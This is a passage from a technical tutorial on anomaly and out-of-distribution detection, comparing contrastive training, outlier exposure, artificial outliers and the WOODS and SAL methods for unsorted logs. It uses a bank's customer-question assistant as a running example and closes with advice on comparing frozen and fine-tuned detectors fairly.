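Every transformation helped when used as a negative, and all except blur hurt when used as a positive. Tack and colleagues suggest choosing the transformation that plain SimCLR separates best from the originals, a test that requires no outliers. This is only a rough guide, because blanking out a patch was easier to separate than noise but helped less. Rotation also helped far more than shuffling, though the two were almost equally easy to separate.

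The contrastive and classification parts of the loss also work better together. Using both scored 94.3%, compared with 91.6% for contrasting rotated copies without the rotation classifier and 88.6% for the classifier alone.

### Better detection without better classification

CSI's advantage over SimCLR does not extend to classification. Tack and colleagues trained an encoder with each method on all ten CIFAR-10 classes without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's features. Accuracy was 90.5% for SimCLR and 90.2% for CSI.

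One explanation is that orientation says little about which class an image belongs to, because photographs of cats and trucks are both usually upright. But to tell an upright cat from a rotated one, the encoder has to represent how a cat's parts are normally arranged, and an anomaly may not fit that arrangement. A builder who chose between SimCLR and CSI by accuracy would have no reason to prefer CSI. (When Tack and colleagues added class labels to both methods, CSI did improve accuracy, from 93.8% to 94.8%.)

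Rotation is the wrong choice when normal images have no natural way up. Cloth, many steel surfaces and many aerial photographs look much the same at any angle, so training the encoder to push rotated copies apart separates images that are all normal. With photographs of textures as ID data and textiles as OOD data, CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with added noise did better.

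The bank has no obvious equivalent of rotation for its questions. Shuffling the words might work, but customers also type ungrammatical questions that the assistant should answer.

Tuning the transformation is difficult without anomalies to test on. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, adjust its strength automatically, using a loss that measures how well the transformed training data match unlabelled validation data. This method suits a factory that keeps unsorted photographs from its production line, some of which show defects.

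### Changing which images attract each other

CSI still pushes normal images away from each other. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (Lunardi, Banabila et al., 2025) proposes a loss called FIRM that treats all normal images as positives for one another. Each artificial outlier, such as a rotated copy, has only its own second view as a positive, so the loss also pushes different outliers apart.

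When Lunardi and colleagues pulled all the artificial outliers together as a second class, AUROC was 86.5% on one-class CIFAR-10 and 58.2% on cats and dogs. FIRM, which does not pull the outliers together, scored 93.4% and 90.4% respectively. The SimCLR loss with the same outliers scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10. With scores averaged over rotations and crops, FIRM reached 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on CIFAR-100, each a little over one point better than CSI.

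Lunardi and colleagues trained on small patches of MVTec-AD's industrial images and used a diffusion model to create realistic defects. With this setup, FIRM reached 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for PatchCore. RAD has since done better with a frozen encoder and no training, so a factory would need a reason other than detection performance to choose contrastive training.

### Why ordinary contrast harms pretrained features

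Starting contrastive training from a pretrained encoder can make detection worse. Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, found that CSI's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.3% to 89.5% when they initialised it with ImageNet weights. They attribute the drop to the rotation classifier. Pretrained features make rotation easy to predict for anomalies as well as normal images, so the difference that CSI relies on shrinks.

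The ordinary contrastive loss, without rotations, has a different problem. A pretrained encoder already places images of one class close together, in nearly the same direction from the origin, so it can reduce the loss quickly by spreading them out. Reiss and Hoshen observed that during training, normal images moved apart, two views of the same image did not become more similar, and detection soon deteriorated.

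Their fix is to measure angles from the centre of the normal data instead of from the origin. Let c be the average of the frozen features of the normal images, after scaling each to length 1. The mean-shifted loss replaces hᵢ in the SimCLR loss with

vᵢ = φ(xᵢ)/‖φ(xᵢ)‖ − c

Suppose there are only two normal images, whose features point 5° to either side of c. Measured from the origin, they are 10° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.985, so the ordinary loss pushes them apart strongly. Measured from c, they already point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. Spreading them further cannot lower their similarity, so training can focus on making two views of the same image agree.

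The table compares CSI, trained from scratch, with encoders pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with the mean-shifted loss. All figures are one-class AUROC.

| Dataset | CSI, from scratch | Mean-shifted, ResNet-18 | Mean-shifted, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 200 training images | 81.3% | 93.1% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 89.6% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
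| Cats vs dogs | 86.3% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| DIOR | 78.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| MVTec-AD | 63.6% | 85.0% | 87.2% |

With the same small network, pretraining made little difference on CIFAR-10 when there were 5,000 training images per class, but added almost 12 points when there were 200. The gain was as large on cats and dogs, despite 10,000 training images per class, probably because ImageNet's labels already distinguish many breeds of both. Pretrained encoders also did better with a larger network, but CSI scored the same 94.3% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152.

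Much of the advantage comes from the pretrained features rather than the mean-shifted training. Reiss and Hoshen's frozen ResNet-152 scored 95.8% on CIFAR-10 with cosine similarity, and mean-shifted training raised that by 1.4 points. Gui and colleagues used similar features without further training and came within 0.6 points of the mean-shifted results on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The gain was larger when the normal data contained several classes, as the bank's logs do. Reiss and Hoshen treated nine CIFAR-10 classes as unlabelled normal data and the tenth as anomalous. The mean-shifted loss reached 85.3%, compared with 80.4% for the frozen encoder with cosine similarity, 79.0% for CSI and 78.5% for PANDA. PANDA pulls every image towards a single centre, whereas the mean-shifted loss only measures angles from the centre.

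Mean-shifted training still collapses the features eventually, though more slowly than PANDA does, so Reiss and Hoshen stopped after 25 epochs. The loss gives no benefit when training from scratch, because the centre of a random encoder's features is not meaningful. It may also fail to separate subtle anomalies. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) applied it to images of children's ears and reported that normal and abnormal images stayed close together after training.

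### Where contrastive training still pays

For ordinary photographs, training an encoder from scratch is now hard to justify. Barkley and colleagues' frozen DINOv3-L, which also used no labels, beat SSD by about 6 points with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set, and by almost 25 points with the sets swapped. CSI scored 89.2% on the first test, slightly below SSD.

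Some comparisons that favour training from scratch used a weak frozen baseline. On one-class CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues' contrastive encoder scored 92.5%, compared with 80.0% for a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50. But PANDA's frozen baseline, a larger ResNet-152 with a nearest-neighbour score, did as well as the contrastive encoder, and switching to cosine similarity improved it.

Better pretrained encoders also tend to make better detectors. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports an R² of 0.91 between the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on an encoder's features and how well a detector built on that encoder finds industrial defects. Someone building a detector for photographs will therefore often gain more from replacing an old encoder than from training it contrastively.

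The case for contrastive training is stronger when no suitable pretrained encoder exists, as in particle physics, where the data are not photographs or text. *Contrastive Learning for Interpretable Anomaly Detection at Collider Experiments* (2026) uses contrastive training rather than reconstruction to look for signs of new physics. A network trained to reconstruct its input can lower its loss fastest by memorising recurring values, without learning how different parts of the data relate.

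*CLEAR* (2026) trains an encoder on particle decays from the BESIII experiment by combining a contrastive loss with a loss computed on partly masked inputs. It then freezes the encoder and uses distances among the features to look for kinds of decay absent from training. Adding the contrastive loss gave tighter clusters and better classification of known decays than the masking loss alone. Detection may not have improved equally, because classification and detection did not improve together in CSI's results.

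Training an encoder this way requires plenty of normal data and some knowledge of which changes leave an example essentially the same. A physicist may know that rotating a collision event around the beam does not change what happened in it, so two rotated versions can serve as positives. Someone with readings from an unfamiliar machine may not know any such change, and a poorly chosen one makes the encoder insensitive to the signal that marks a fault.

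The bank is in neither position, because good text encoders exist and its logs contain many intents. If tests on held-out clusters of questions suggest that the frozen features are inadequate, the bank could try contrastive training from the pretrained weights, with angles measured from the centre of its own data. Reiss and Hoshen tested their loss only on images, so the bank should keep the frozen detector as a comparison.

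## Training the encoder with example outliers

Contrastive training never uses an input that the detector should reject, so the builder has to guess which differences will matter. A bank that has examples of unsupported questions, or other text that can stand in for them, can also train its encoder on those. But the detector may then learn to reject only inputs like its examples.

### The outlier-exposure loss

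Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added one term to the ordinary classification loss. Let p_c(x) be the softmax probability of class c, out of K classes. For an ID example x with label y and an outlier x′, the loss is

L = −log p_y(x) + λ · [ −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′) ]

The term in brackets is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, a uniform output has an outlier loss of −log 0.1, or 2.30. An output of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a loss of −(log 0.91 + 9 log 0.01)/10, or 4.15. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class c is p_c − 1/K, which is 0.81 for the confident class and −0.09 for each of the others. Training therefore lowers the top logit and raises the others, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of outliers falls.

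Hendrycks and colleagues started from classifiers already trained on the ID data and fine-tuned them with this loss for ten epochs on images and two on text. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. For CIFAR, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, with the CIFAR images removed. For Places365, a set of scene photographs, they came from a large version of ImageNet, and for the text classifiers they were sentences from Wikipedia. The test outliers came from other datasets.

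| ID data | MSP, AUROC before | MSP, AUROC after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 61.6% | 89.3% |

These gains made outlier exposure a standard method, but they are little evidence of how much outliers would help a current encoder, because most of the networks were small and had no large-scale pretraining. On film reviews, frozen RoBERTa with all-layer Mahalanobis features later did much better without any outliers, though against different OOD texts. Even with outlier exposure, the CIFAR-100 classifier had to reject 38.5% of ID images to catch 95% of the outliers, down from 62.7% without it.

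Outlier exposure also works without class labels. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a density model of CIFAR-10 images to give outliers a lower likelihood than ID images by at least a fixed margin. The original model usually gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, resulting in an AUROC of 15.8%. Outlier exposure raised this AUROC to 75.8%, and the average AUROC over eight OOD datasets from 65.8% to 83.7%.

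### How the choice of outliers biases the detector

The outlier term rewards any cue that separates the outliers from the ID data, even if it has nothing to do with the task. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. In their text experiments, detection improved significantly when they processed the outliers to look more like the ID data, which removed some of the easy cues. If the bank trained its encoder to tell customers' questions from encyclopedia sentences, the encoder could succeed by checking for the word "my", and it would then mistake a mortgage request for a supported question.

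The variety of the example outliers matters more than their number. Cutting the set from 80 million web images to 50,000 barely changed detection. But a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers did hardly better at detection than one trained without outliers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers to 30 helped considerably, and adding more helped very little.

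The training outliers don't have to resemble the inputs that the detector will receive later. A house-number classifier trained with photographs of natural scenes as outliers also got better at detecting emojis. House numbers are so uniform that the network can learn what they have in common by comparing them with almost any varied set of pictures. Unrelated outliers are less likely to help a bank whose unsupported requests look almost the same as its supported ones.

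Choosing only difficult outliers can also make a model worse at detecting obvious ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest outliers more weight, their model got better at detecting the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at detecting obvious ones such as noise. A bank that collects near-miss requests should therefore keep some unrelated text in its training set.

### Public text as outliers

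Xu, Ren and colleagues, whose all-layer detector served as a frozen baseline earlier, also tested two ways of fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa without intent labels. The first continues pretraining on the ID texts by having the encoder predict hidden words. The second uses outliers from Wikipedia and a collection of books, both of which the encoders had already learned from in pretraining. It works as follows:

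1. Sample as many public sentences as there are ID training texts.
2. Add a new output layer, and train it together with the whole encoder to tell the ID texts from the public sentences.
3. Set the new output layer aside, and fit the all-layer Mahalanobis detector to the fine-tuned encoder's features of the ID texts.

The table compares AUROC for the frozen encoders, each kind of training, and hidden-word prediction followed by outlier classification.

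| Encoder and ID data | Frozen | Hidden words | Outlier classification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLINC150 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| RoBERTa, CLINC150 | 78.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| BERT, film reviews | 93.3% | 93.6% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

On CLINC150, the two kinds of training raised RoBERTa's score by 1.5 and 1.9 points separately, but by 5.8 points together. On film reviews, the frozen RoBERTa encoder already scored 99.8%, which left almost no room for improvement. Outlier classification alone lowered the score to 99.2%, with four times as many misranked pairs.

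Step 3 is essential. When Xu, Ren and colleagues used the new output layer itself as the detector, AUROC on CLINC150 was only 68.3% with BERT and 62.1% with RoBERTa, well below the frozen encoders' scores. CLINC150's unsupported queries are short requests to an assistant, like its supported ones, so a classifier that learned to recognise encyclopedia sentences is unlikely to reject them. The Mahalanobis score uses the outliers only through their effect on the features, and can still respond to other differences between supported and unsupported queries.

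Barkley and colleagues' frozen Qwen3-4B, which used no example outliers, has since beaten all the CLINC150 results, but on film reviews it scored below every RoBERTa result in the table. Leaving out the RoBERTa rows would make the newer encoder look closer to the best older method than it is.

### A few known outliers

Sometimes the bank knows which unsupported requests keep coming in. Fort and colleagues studied this case with one to 100 example images from each OOD class. They trained only a head on the outliers, using either a frozen R50+ViT encoder or one they had first fine-tuned on the ID classes.

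The head has one output for each of the K ID classes and one for each of the O outlier classes. The detector adds up the probabilities of the ID classes, and a low total marks an anomaly. Because outliers are scarce, training repeats each of them

(number of ID examples / number of outliers) × (O/K)

times. With 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, ten outlier classes and one image from each, this is 5,000 × 0.1, or 500 repeats. Each outlier class then carries as much weight as a CIFAR-100 class, which has 500 training images. The results are for CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data.

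| Outliers per class | Frozen encoder | Encoder fine-tuned on ID data |
|---|---|---|
| None (Mahalanobis) | – | 96.2% |
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

Ten outlier images helped the fine-tuned encoder more than 1,000 helped the frozen one. Fine-tuning had already gathered each class into a compact cluster, so the head could learn from one image roughly where the rest of its class would fall. Giving the head each outlier's class label also mattered more with the frozen encoder.

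These outliers came from the same ten classes as the test images, so the experiment measures detection of known outliers, not unforeseen ones. If the bank trains on ten mortgage questions, it should expect to catch other mortgage questions. But the loss doesn't ensure that a question about cryptocurrency will be assigned to an outlier class instead of a supported intent about transfers. The bank should therefore use such a head alongside its distance score, not in place of it.

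A few outliers may also help much less when they have no common theme. For example, the 100 unsupported CLINC150 queries that made BERT worse at detection covered many unrelated subjects, and a single class for all of them is hard to learn from so few examples. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a classifier with a reject class, even with outlier exposure, performed worse than one trained to give outliers a uniform output.

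Bacteria are a more realistic example of outliers that become known over time. Fort and colleagues raised AUROC from about 77% to 86% by using ten DNA sequences from each of the 60 new classes. A laboratory could do this after discovering the new bacteria, but the 86% doesn't measure how well the detector would recognize bacteria that are still undiscovered.

A model trained on both images and text can use the names of the outlier classes instead of example images. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the ID and OOD classes and measured how much of the total probability it assigned to the ID names. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, AUROC was 94.7%, compared with 69.5% when CLIP had only the ID names. Against house numbers, adding the word "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%. The builder still had to know what the outliers would be.

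### Outliers when there is one normal class

Outliers also solve the main problem of the compactness loss. An encoder that maps everything to the same point can't tell outliers from normal images, so feature collapse no longer minimises the loss. Reiss and colleagues used this in a version of PANDA that trains the pretrained encoder and a linear layer w together, with

L = −Σ_normal log[1 − σ(w·φ(x))] − Σ_outliers log σ(w·φ(x′))

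where σ is the sigmoid function and w·φ(x) is the anomaly score. This is ordinary two-class classification. PANDA without outliers here uses elastic weight consolidation.

| Dataset | Frozen | PANDA without outliers | PANDA with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 94.1% | 94.1% | 97.3% |
| DIOR | 93.0% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
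| Cats vs dogs | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |

On Fashion-MNIST and on cats and dogs, training with outliers gave worse results than leaving the encoder frozen. Fashion-MNIST's pictures are all greyscale and the outliers were mostly colour photographs, so Reiss and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to detect colour. This would help it reject the outliers in training but not the anomalies in the test, which are also greyscale. For cats and dogs, the outliers were probably too different from either animal to teach the network what distinguishes cats from dogs.

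In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) asked how many outlier images a detector needs. They trained networks from scratch to separate one normal class from random web images. With the full set of outliers, an ordinary two-class classifier reached an AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on ImageNet-30, beating CSI, which uses no outliers, by 1.8 and 6.1 points. On ImageNet-30, about 256 random outliers were enough to beat CSI.

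With fewer outliers than that, the form of the loss starts to matter. An ordinary classifier accepts everything on one side of a boundary, including inputs very far from the normal data. Liznerski and colleagues compared it with a loss that accepts only a ball around the origin:

- for a normal input, ‖φ(x)‖²
- for an outlier, −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x′)‖²))

A normal input whose features have a squared length of 0.1 has a loss of 0.1, but an outlier with the same features has a loss of 2.35. Increasing the outlier's squared length to 3 lowers its loss to 0.05. An unforeseen anomaly then counts as anomalous if its features are far from the origin in any direction. This loss worked better than the classifier when training used fewer than about 32 outliers on ImageNet-30 and on a set of bird photographs, or fewer than about eight on CIFAR-10.

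A single outlier can greatly improve detection or harm it. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single outlier for each normal class. In tests on ten ImageNet classes, the best outliers gave an average AUROC of 79.3% with the ball-shaped loss, and the worst gave 26.3% with the ordinary classifier, far below chance. The worst outliers often had colours similar to the normal images. The search used the test anomalies to judge each outlier, so someone building a detector couldn't run it, but the range of results shows how risky it is to rely on a few examples.

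Training needs more example outliers when the normal data has several classes. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all but one of the classes as normal, both losses needed larger outlier sets to do well. The bank's data, with 150 intents, is closer to this case than to one with a single normal class.

Random photographs were of little use as example outliers for detecting industrial defects. On MVTec-AD, the ball-shaped loss scored about 70% and the classifier 66%, even with all of ImageNet as outliers, while methods built on pretrained features reached about 99%. Adding more photographs made little difference because they don't show what defects such as a scratched screw look like.

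Liznerski and colleagues also tried using no outlier images. They used CLIP to measure whether an image matched "a photo of a" followed by the name of the normal class better than it matched "a photo of something". They then fine-tuned CLIP with outliers for comparison.

| Dataset | From scratch, with outliers | CLIP, no training | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
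| ImageNet-30 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Birds | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Textures | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

Outliers helped very little where CLIP already represented the classes well, as with birds and ImageNet-30. They helped most on handwritten digits, where CLIP alone was close to chance and the outliers were handwritten letters. On Fashion-MNIST, Liznerski and colleagues used greyscale photographs as outliers, which removed the colour cue, and outliers helped. This supports the colour explanation, but the encoder and method also differ from PANDA's, so colour may not account for the whole difference. Matching the outliers to the ID data in format takes little effort and is worth doing in any case.

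### Artificial outliers

Developers without suitable outliers can try to generate them. An early approach is to train an image generator alongside the classifier to produce images near the edge of the ID data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while further training with real web images raised it to 97.2%.

A simpler method alters the ID images themselves. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rotated images, blurred them, added noise, blanked out patches, shuffled pieces and applied an edge filter. They then fine-tuned an existing classifier for ten epochs, adding a loss that gives an altered image x̃ a higher energy than an ordinary image x:

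−log σ([E(x̃) − E(x)]/β)

E is the energy score, and β sets how large the difference has to be before the loss becomes small. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, for which they added a seventh, more varied alteration, the AUROC of the energy score changed as follows.

| OOD data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 82.0% | 98.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 79.2% | 95.7% |
| Textures | 78.4% | 90.3% |
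| Tiny ImageNet | 82.8% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 75.2% |

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, average AUROC over six OOD datasets rose from 80.2% to 88.0%, but on CIFAR-10, the nearest OOD dataset, AUROC fell and FPR95 rose from 59.2% to 69.9%. One likely reason is that altered images have unusual shapes and textures, as house numbers do, while a CIFAR-10 truck looks as ordinary as a CIFAR-100 bus. The loss did not occur with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, where the same method raised AUROC from 86.4% to 91.5%. Anyone who trains with artificial outliers should check near-OOD detection separately, because the average can hide a loss there.

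Other methods create outliers by perturbing the features of ID images, so they don't need to generate whole images. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, two of these methods, VOS and NPOS, averaged about 81% on CIFAR-100, barely better than the energy score without outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, VOS matched the energy score at 79.1%, while NPOS scored lower, at 75.4%.

Artificial outliers make more sense when the builder knows roughly what an anomaly looks like. FoundAD and FIRM, for example, use artificial defects that imitate local damage. Even so, both did slightly worse on MVTec-AD than detectors that require no training.

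The bank could ask a language model to write plausible requests for services the bank doesn't offer. Someone would still have to check these requests against the full list of intents, as with the queries that crowd workers wrote for CLINC150. The bank should also test the trained encoder on real unsupported questions, because the encoder might learn to recognise the language model's style.

### Learning from unsorted logs

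The bank already has real unsupported questions in its logs, mixed in with supported ones. If a share π of the logged questions is unsupported, the logs follow the distribution

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

Treating every logged question as an outlier would be a mistake when most of them are supported. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called WOODS that avoids this. It trains the detector to accept as few of the unsorted inputs as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the labelled ID examples and keeping the classification loss below a limit.

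Let a_in and a_out be the shares of supported and unsupported questions that the detector accepts, and let π be the share of logged questions that are unsupported. The detector then accepts a share (1 − π)a_in + πa_out of the logs. The method works because the constraint keeps the first term from falling, so training can lower the total only by rejecting more unsupported questions. Suppose 10% of the logged questions are unsupported, and the detector accepts 95% of the supported questions and half of the unsupported ones. It accepts 85.5% + 5% = 90.5% of the logs. Rejecting the other half of the unsupported questions would lower that total by 5 percentage points. If only 1% of the logs were unsupported, the same change would lower the total by just half a percentage point, which is harder for training to pick up.

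In practice, WOODS replaces these shares with smooth functions of the energy score and starts from an already deployed classifier. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-100 as ID data. The outliers in the unsorted data came from the same dataset as the test outliers in the first row below, and from a collection of random web images in the other rows. The "five datasets" figures are averages of FPR95 over house numbers, textures, scenes and two versions of LSUN, another set of scenes.

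| Outliers in the unsorted data | Share of outliers | Test outliers | Outlier exposure | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 10% | Five datasets | 18.9% | 11.5% |
| Random web images | 10% | Five datasets | 73.6% | 54.3% |
| Random web images | 10% | Random web images | 72.2% | 55.5% |
| Random web images | 100% | Five datasets | 45.0% | 46.6% |

WOODS clearly helps when the training data mix outliers with in-distribution examples. Ordinary outlier exposure does slightly better when the data are all outliers, so WOODS is useful mainly because it doesn't require sorting the data first.

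The best results depend on the training and test outliers being of the same narrow kind. When the training outliers were random web images, FPR95 was about 55%, both on more of those images and on five other datasets. The detector hadn't learned to detect either very well from such a varied mixture. A Mahalanobis score that used no outliers was only about five points worse on those five datasets, at 59.6%.

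WOODS also performed better when outliers made up more of the unsorted data. On the random web images, its FPR95 was 45.0% when half of the unsorted data were outliers and 62.5% when only 5% were. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested WOODS on plant diseases with unsorted data that were half outliers, probably a much larger share than a bank would find in its logs.

### SAL and its guarantee

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, sort the data first and then train on the result. Their method, SAL, has five steps:

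1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data, and compute the average gradient of its loss on those data.
2. For each unsorted input, treat the classifier's own prediction as the label, compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss, and subtract the average ID gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v along which these differences are largest overall, and score each input by the squared length of its difference along v, ((gᵢ − ḡ)·v)².
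4. Keep the inputs that score higher than 95% of the ID examples as candidate outliers.
5. Train a detector to separate the ID data from the candidates, while continuing to train the classifier.

Training has made the gradients small on ID data, so a large gradient suggests that the classifier cannot classify an input well. But the gradient is close to zero whenever the classifier is very confident in its prediction, so this filter will tend to miss outliers that look exactly like a known class.

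Du and colleagues measured the filter's errors using texture images as the outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the filter wrongly kept 3.7% of the ID images and missed 30% of the outliers. If 100 of 1,000 unsorted images were outliers, it would keep about 70 of them along with 33 ID images, so almost a third of the images it kept would be ID. With CIFAR-10, which is easier to classify, the error rates were 1.8% and 17%.

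These errors did little harm to the final detector. In the test where the unsorted outliers matched the test outliers, SAL's average FPR95 was 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for the best version of WOODS. Most of the difference came from photographs of scenes, where SAL cut FPR95 from 29.6% to 3.5%. Replacing the filter's score with another gradient-based score raised SAL's average to 23.8%.

Du and colleagues also proved a bound on the detector's error. In simplified form, with probability at least 0.89,

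error of SAL's detector ≤ lowest possible error + A·δ + B·R* + terms that shrink with more data

Here δ bounds the main part of the fraction of outliers that the filter misses, and R* is the lowest loss that any classifier of the chosen type could reach on the ID data. If the known classes are easy to tell apart and the outliers' gradients differ enough from those of the ID data, δ and R* are both close to zero, and the detector is nearly as good as one trained on perfectly sorted data.

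The proof requires more data as the number of trainable weights grows, and a modern encoder has far more weights than a bank has questions to train on. B also contains the factor (1 − π)/π, which is 9 when 10% of the data are outliers and 99 when 1% are, so the guarantee weakens as outliers become rarer. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only new outliers from the same distribution as those in the unsorted data.

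That last condition is reasonable for requests that customers make every month, but not for requests prompted by a new product or kind of fraud. Katz-Samuels et al. and Du et al. both ran their main tests on small image networks, so a bank that applies either method to a pretrained text encoder should train on older logs and test on questions from later months.

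## Comparing frozen and fine-tuned detectors fairly

Once the bank has fine-tuned an encoder, it needs to know whether the new detector catches more unsupported questions than the frozen one did. Published comparisons often can't settle this, because the encoders also differ in size, pretraining data or score. A fair test changes only the fine-tuning:

1. Start from one pretrained checkpoint. Keep one copy frozen and fine-tune the other, with the same in-distribution (ID) examples and preprocessing for both.
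2. Fit the same scores to both encoders, such as kNN and the label-free and relative Mahalanobis distances, with and without normalised features.
3. Choose the best score and settings for each encoder on validation data. Any unsupported questions used here must cover different topics from those in the test.
4. Repeat the fine-tuning with at least three random seeds.
5. Run the test once. Report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, alongside accuracy on supported questions.

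The choice of scoring method can change how much fine-tuning appears to help. On CLINC150, Xu, Ren and colleagues raised BERT's AUROC from 0.767 to 0.821 by fine-tuning, a gain of 5.4 points. But Barkley and colleagues reached 0.815 with a frozen BERT by scoring it with ReSCOPED, only 0.6 points below the fine-tuned version. ReSCOPED might improve the fine-tuned encoder too, so neither gap is a fair estimate of what fine-tuning adds.

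Repeated runs matter more for some scores than for others. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained most networks three times. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, the standard deviation of AUROC was 2.4 points with Mahalanobis distance and 0.2 with kNN. A frozen encoder with a fixed formula gives the same result every time, so the bank should also vary the sample of ID questions for both detectors.

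A comparison should include classification accuracy, because training can improve detection while lowering accuracy. In the same benchmark, CSI reached an AUROC of 89.5% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, compared with 88.0% for an ordinary classifier scored by maximum softmax probability (MSP). But CSI misclassified 8.8% of ID images, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary classifier. Scoring the ordinary classifier with kNN instead of MSP raised its AUROC to 90.6% without reducing its accuracy.

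The bank's test set may also be too small to show which detector is better. If a detector accepts 30 of 100 unsupported questions, the 95% confidence interval for its FPR95 runs from about 21% to 39%. Comparing the detectors question by question helps. Suppose the frozen detector accepts 38 questions and the fine-tuned one accepts 30. If they disagree on 12 questions, the frozen detector alone accepts 10 and the fine-tuned one alone accepts 2. Two equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. If they disagree on 28, the split is 18 to 10, which would happen about 18% of the time.

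### When the test gives the answer away

Differences in resolution can reveal which images are OOD, so Barkley and colleagues shrank all their small images to the same size. Zhang and colleagues instead left out resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect. Such cues probably favour the frozen encoder, since training on class labels does little to make an encoder keep information about blur.

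Text has similar cues. If the supported questions come from customer logs and the unsupported ones from paid writers, they may differ in length, spelling or punctuation. The bank can check by training a simple classifier on those properties alone. If the classifier separates the two sets, the test needs better-matched questions.

Pretraining data may contain the supposed outliers. The near-OOD set SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21k classes outside ImageNet-1k, but many encoders were pretrained with ImageNet-21k's labels. The test is still valid, because OOD is defined relative to the task's data, but the results may be too optimistic for someone whose anomalies are absent from the pretraining data. Using the same checkpoint gives both detectors the same exposure, though the frozen copy may benefit more because fine-tuning can overwrite what the encoder learned in pretraining.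 CLINC150, which has been public since 2019, may also be in a language model's pretraining data. Private questions that customers asked after pretraining ended are a safer test.

Fort and colleagues used outliers more directly in their work on DNA. They used validation outliers to choose the checkpoint and also added the unlabelled validation sequences to the pretraining data. The test outliers came from other classes, and a laboratory could pretrain on its own unsorted samples in the same way. But the result does not show what a detector can achieve with ID data alone.

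Leaving a supposed outlier class in the ID data has the opposite effect and makes a good detector score poorly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that treated memos as OOD, although memos were in the data used to train the encoder and fit the detectors. AUROC was 0.634 for kNN and 0.326 for a detector that measures how features change when parts of the network are switched off. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the encoder, AUROC rose to 0.924 and 0.911, respectively. The bank could make this mistake by holding out an intent for testing but leaving that intent's questions among the stored neighbours.

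According to Balachandran, a test may have such a leak if a linear classifier separates the supposed outliers from the ID data almost perfectly but every detector fitted on ID data alone has an AUROC below 0.65. This pattern appeared in 18 of 20 deliberately leaked tests and one of 32 clean ones. It also appeared in one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard but has no such leak. The pattern is therefore a reason to check the data, but it doesn't prove there is a leak.

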